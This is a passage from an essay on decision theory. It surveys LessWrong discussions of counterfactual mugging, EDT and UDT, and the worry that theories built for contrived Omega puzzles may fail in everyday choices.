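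The commenter replied that if the simulation pays, the real person is certain to get the prize, because a perfect Omega will have predicted the same choice. An EDT agent who cares about the real person would count this as good news, and she would pay if she thought she was equally likely to be real or simulated. Bill's hobby therefore reverses EDT's recommendation, even though it changes nobody's winnings. I would hesitate to treat a person's willingness to pay as evidence for any theory without knowing whether she thinks she might be a simulation.

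### Theories tuned to strange cases

In August 2009, a LessWrong contributor warned that a theory designed to succeed in cases like the mugging might do worse in ordinary ones. The post describes a "Pathological Decision Challenge", in which Omega gives an agent standard puzzles such as Newcomb's problem. Without telling her, Omega will also pay her an enormous bonus if she fails to give the normal rational answer to any of them. But she doesn't get the bonus if she would have failed on purpose had she known about it. A way of choosing that wins this bonus will presumably do badly almost everywhere else.

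One commenter replied that this being isn't Omega, who by stipulation tells people the whole truth about their payoffs. The commenter also argued that Parfit's hitchhiker, Newcomb's problem and the mugging don't reward irrationality, and that a method which succeeds in them will also succeed in the everyday situations they exaggerate. This is convincing for the hitchhiker, since people often have to be trusted before they can benefit, but less so for the mugging, given how much the everyday analogies leave out.

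Others pointed out that every method of choosing fails in some possible problem, so a good one should suit the world we live in. Dai similarly asked in 2019 whether theorists should look for the best trade-offs across the problems we can expect to face. A commenter under *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gave the extreme example of a theory that always recommends jumping off the nearest cliff, which will win in a few contrived situations but "won't win on average".

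The contributor agreed that the bonus was contrived, but worried that some later extension of the mugging might do the same damage less noticeably. Nobody in the thread offered a general test for telling such cases apart.

The warning applies more directly to anyone who takes "pay Omega" as a rule for daily life than to UDT, because UDT agrees with ordinary updating in most everyday choices. Another reply to the post advised people who meet a supposed Omega to assume at first that he is a human trying to fool them, and to keep their money until they have extraordinary evidence that he isn't.
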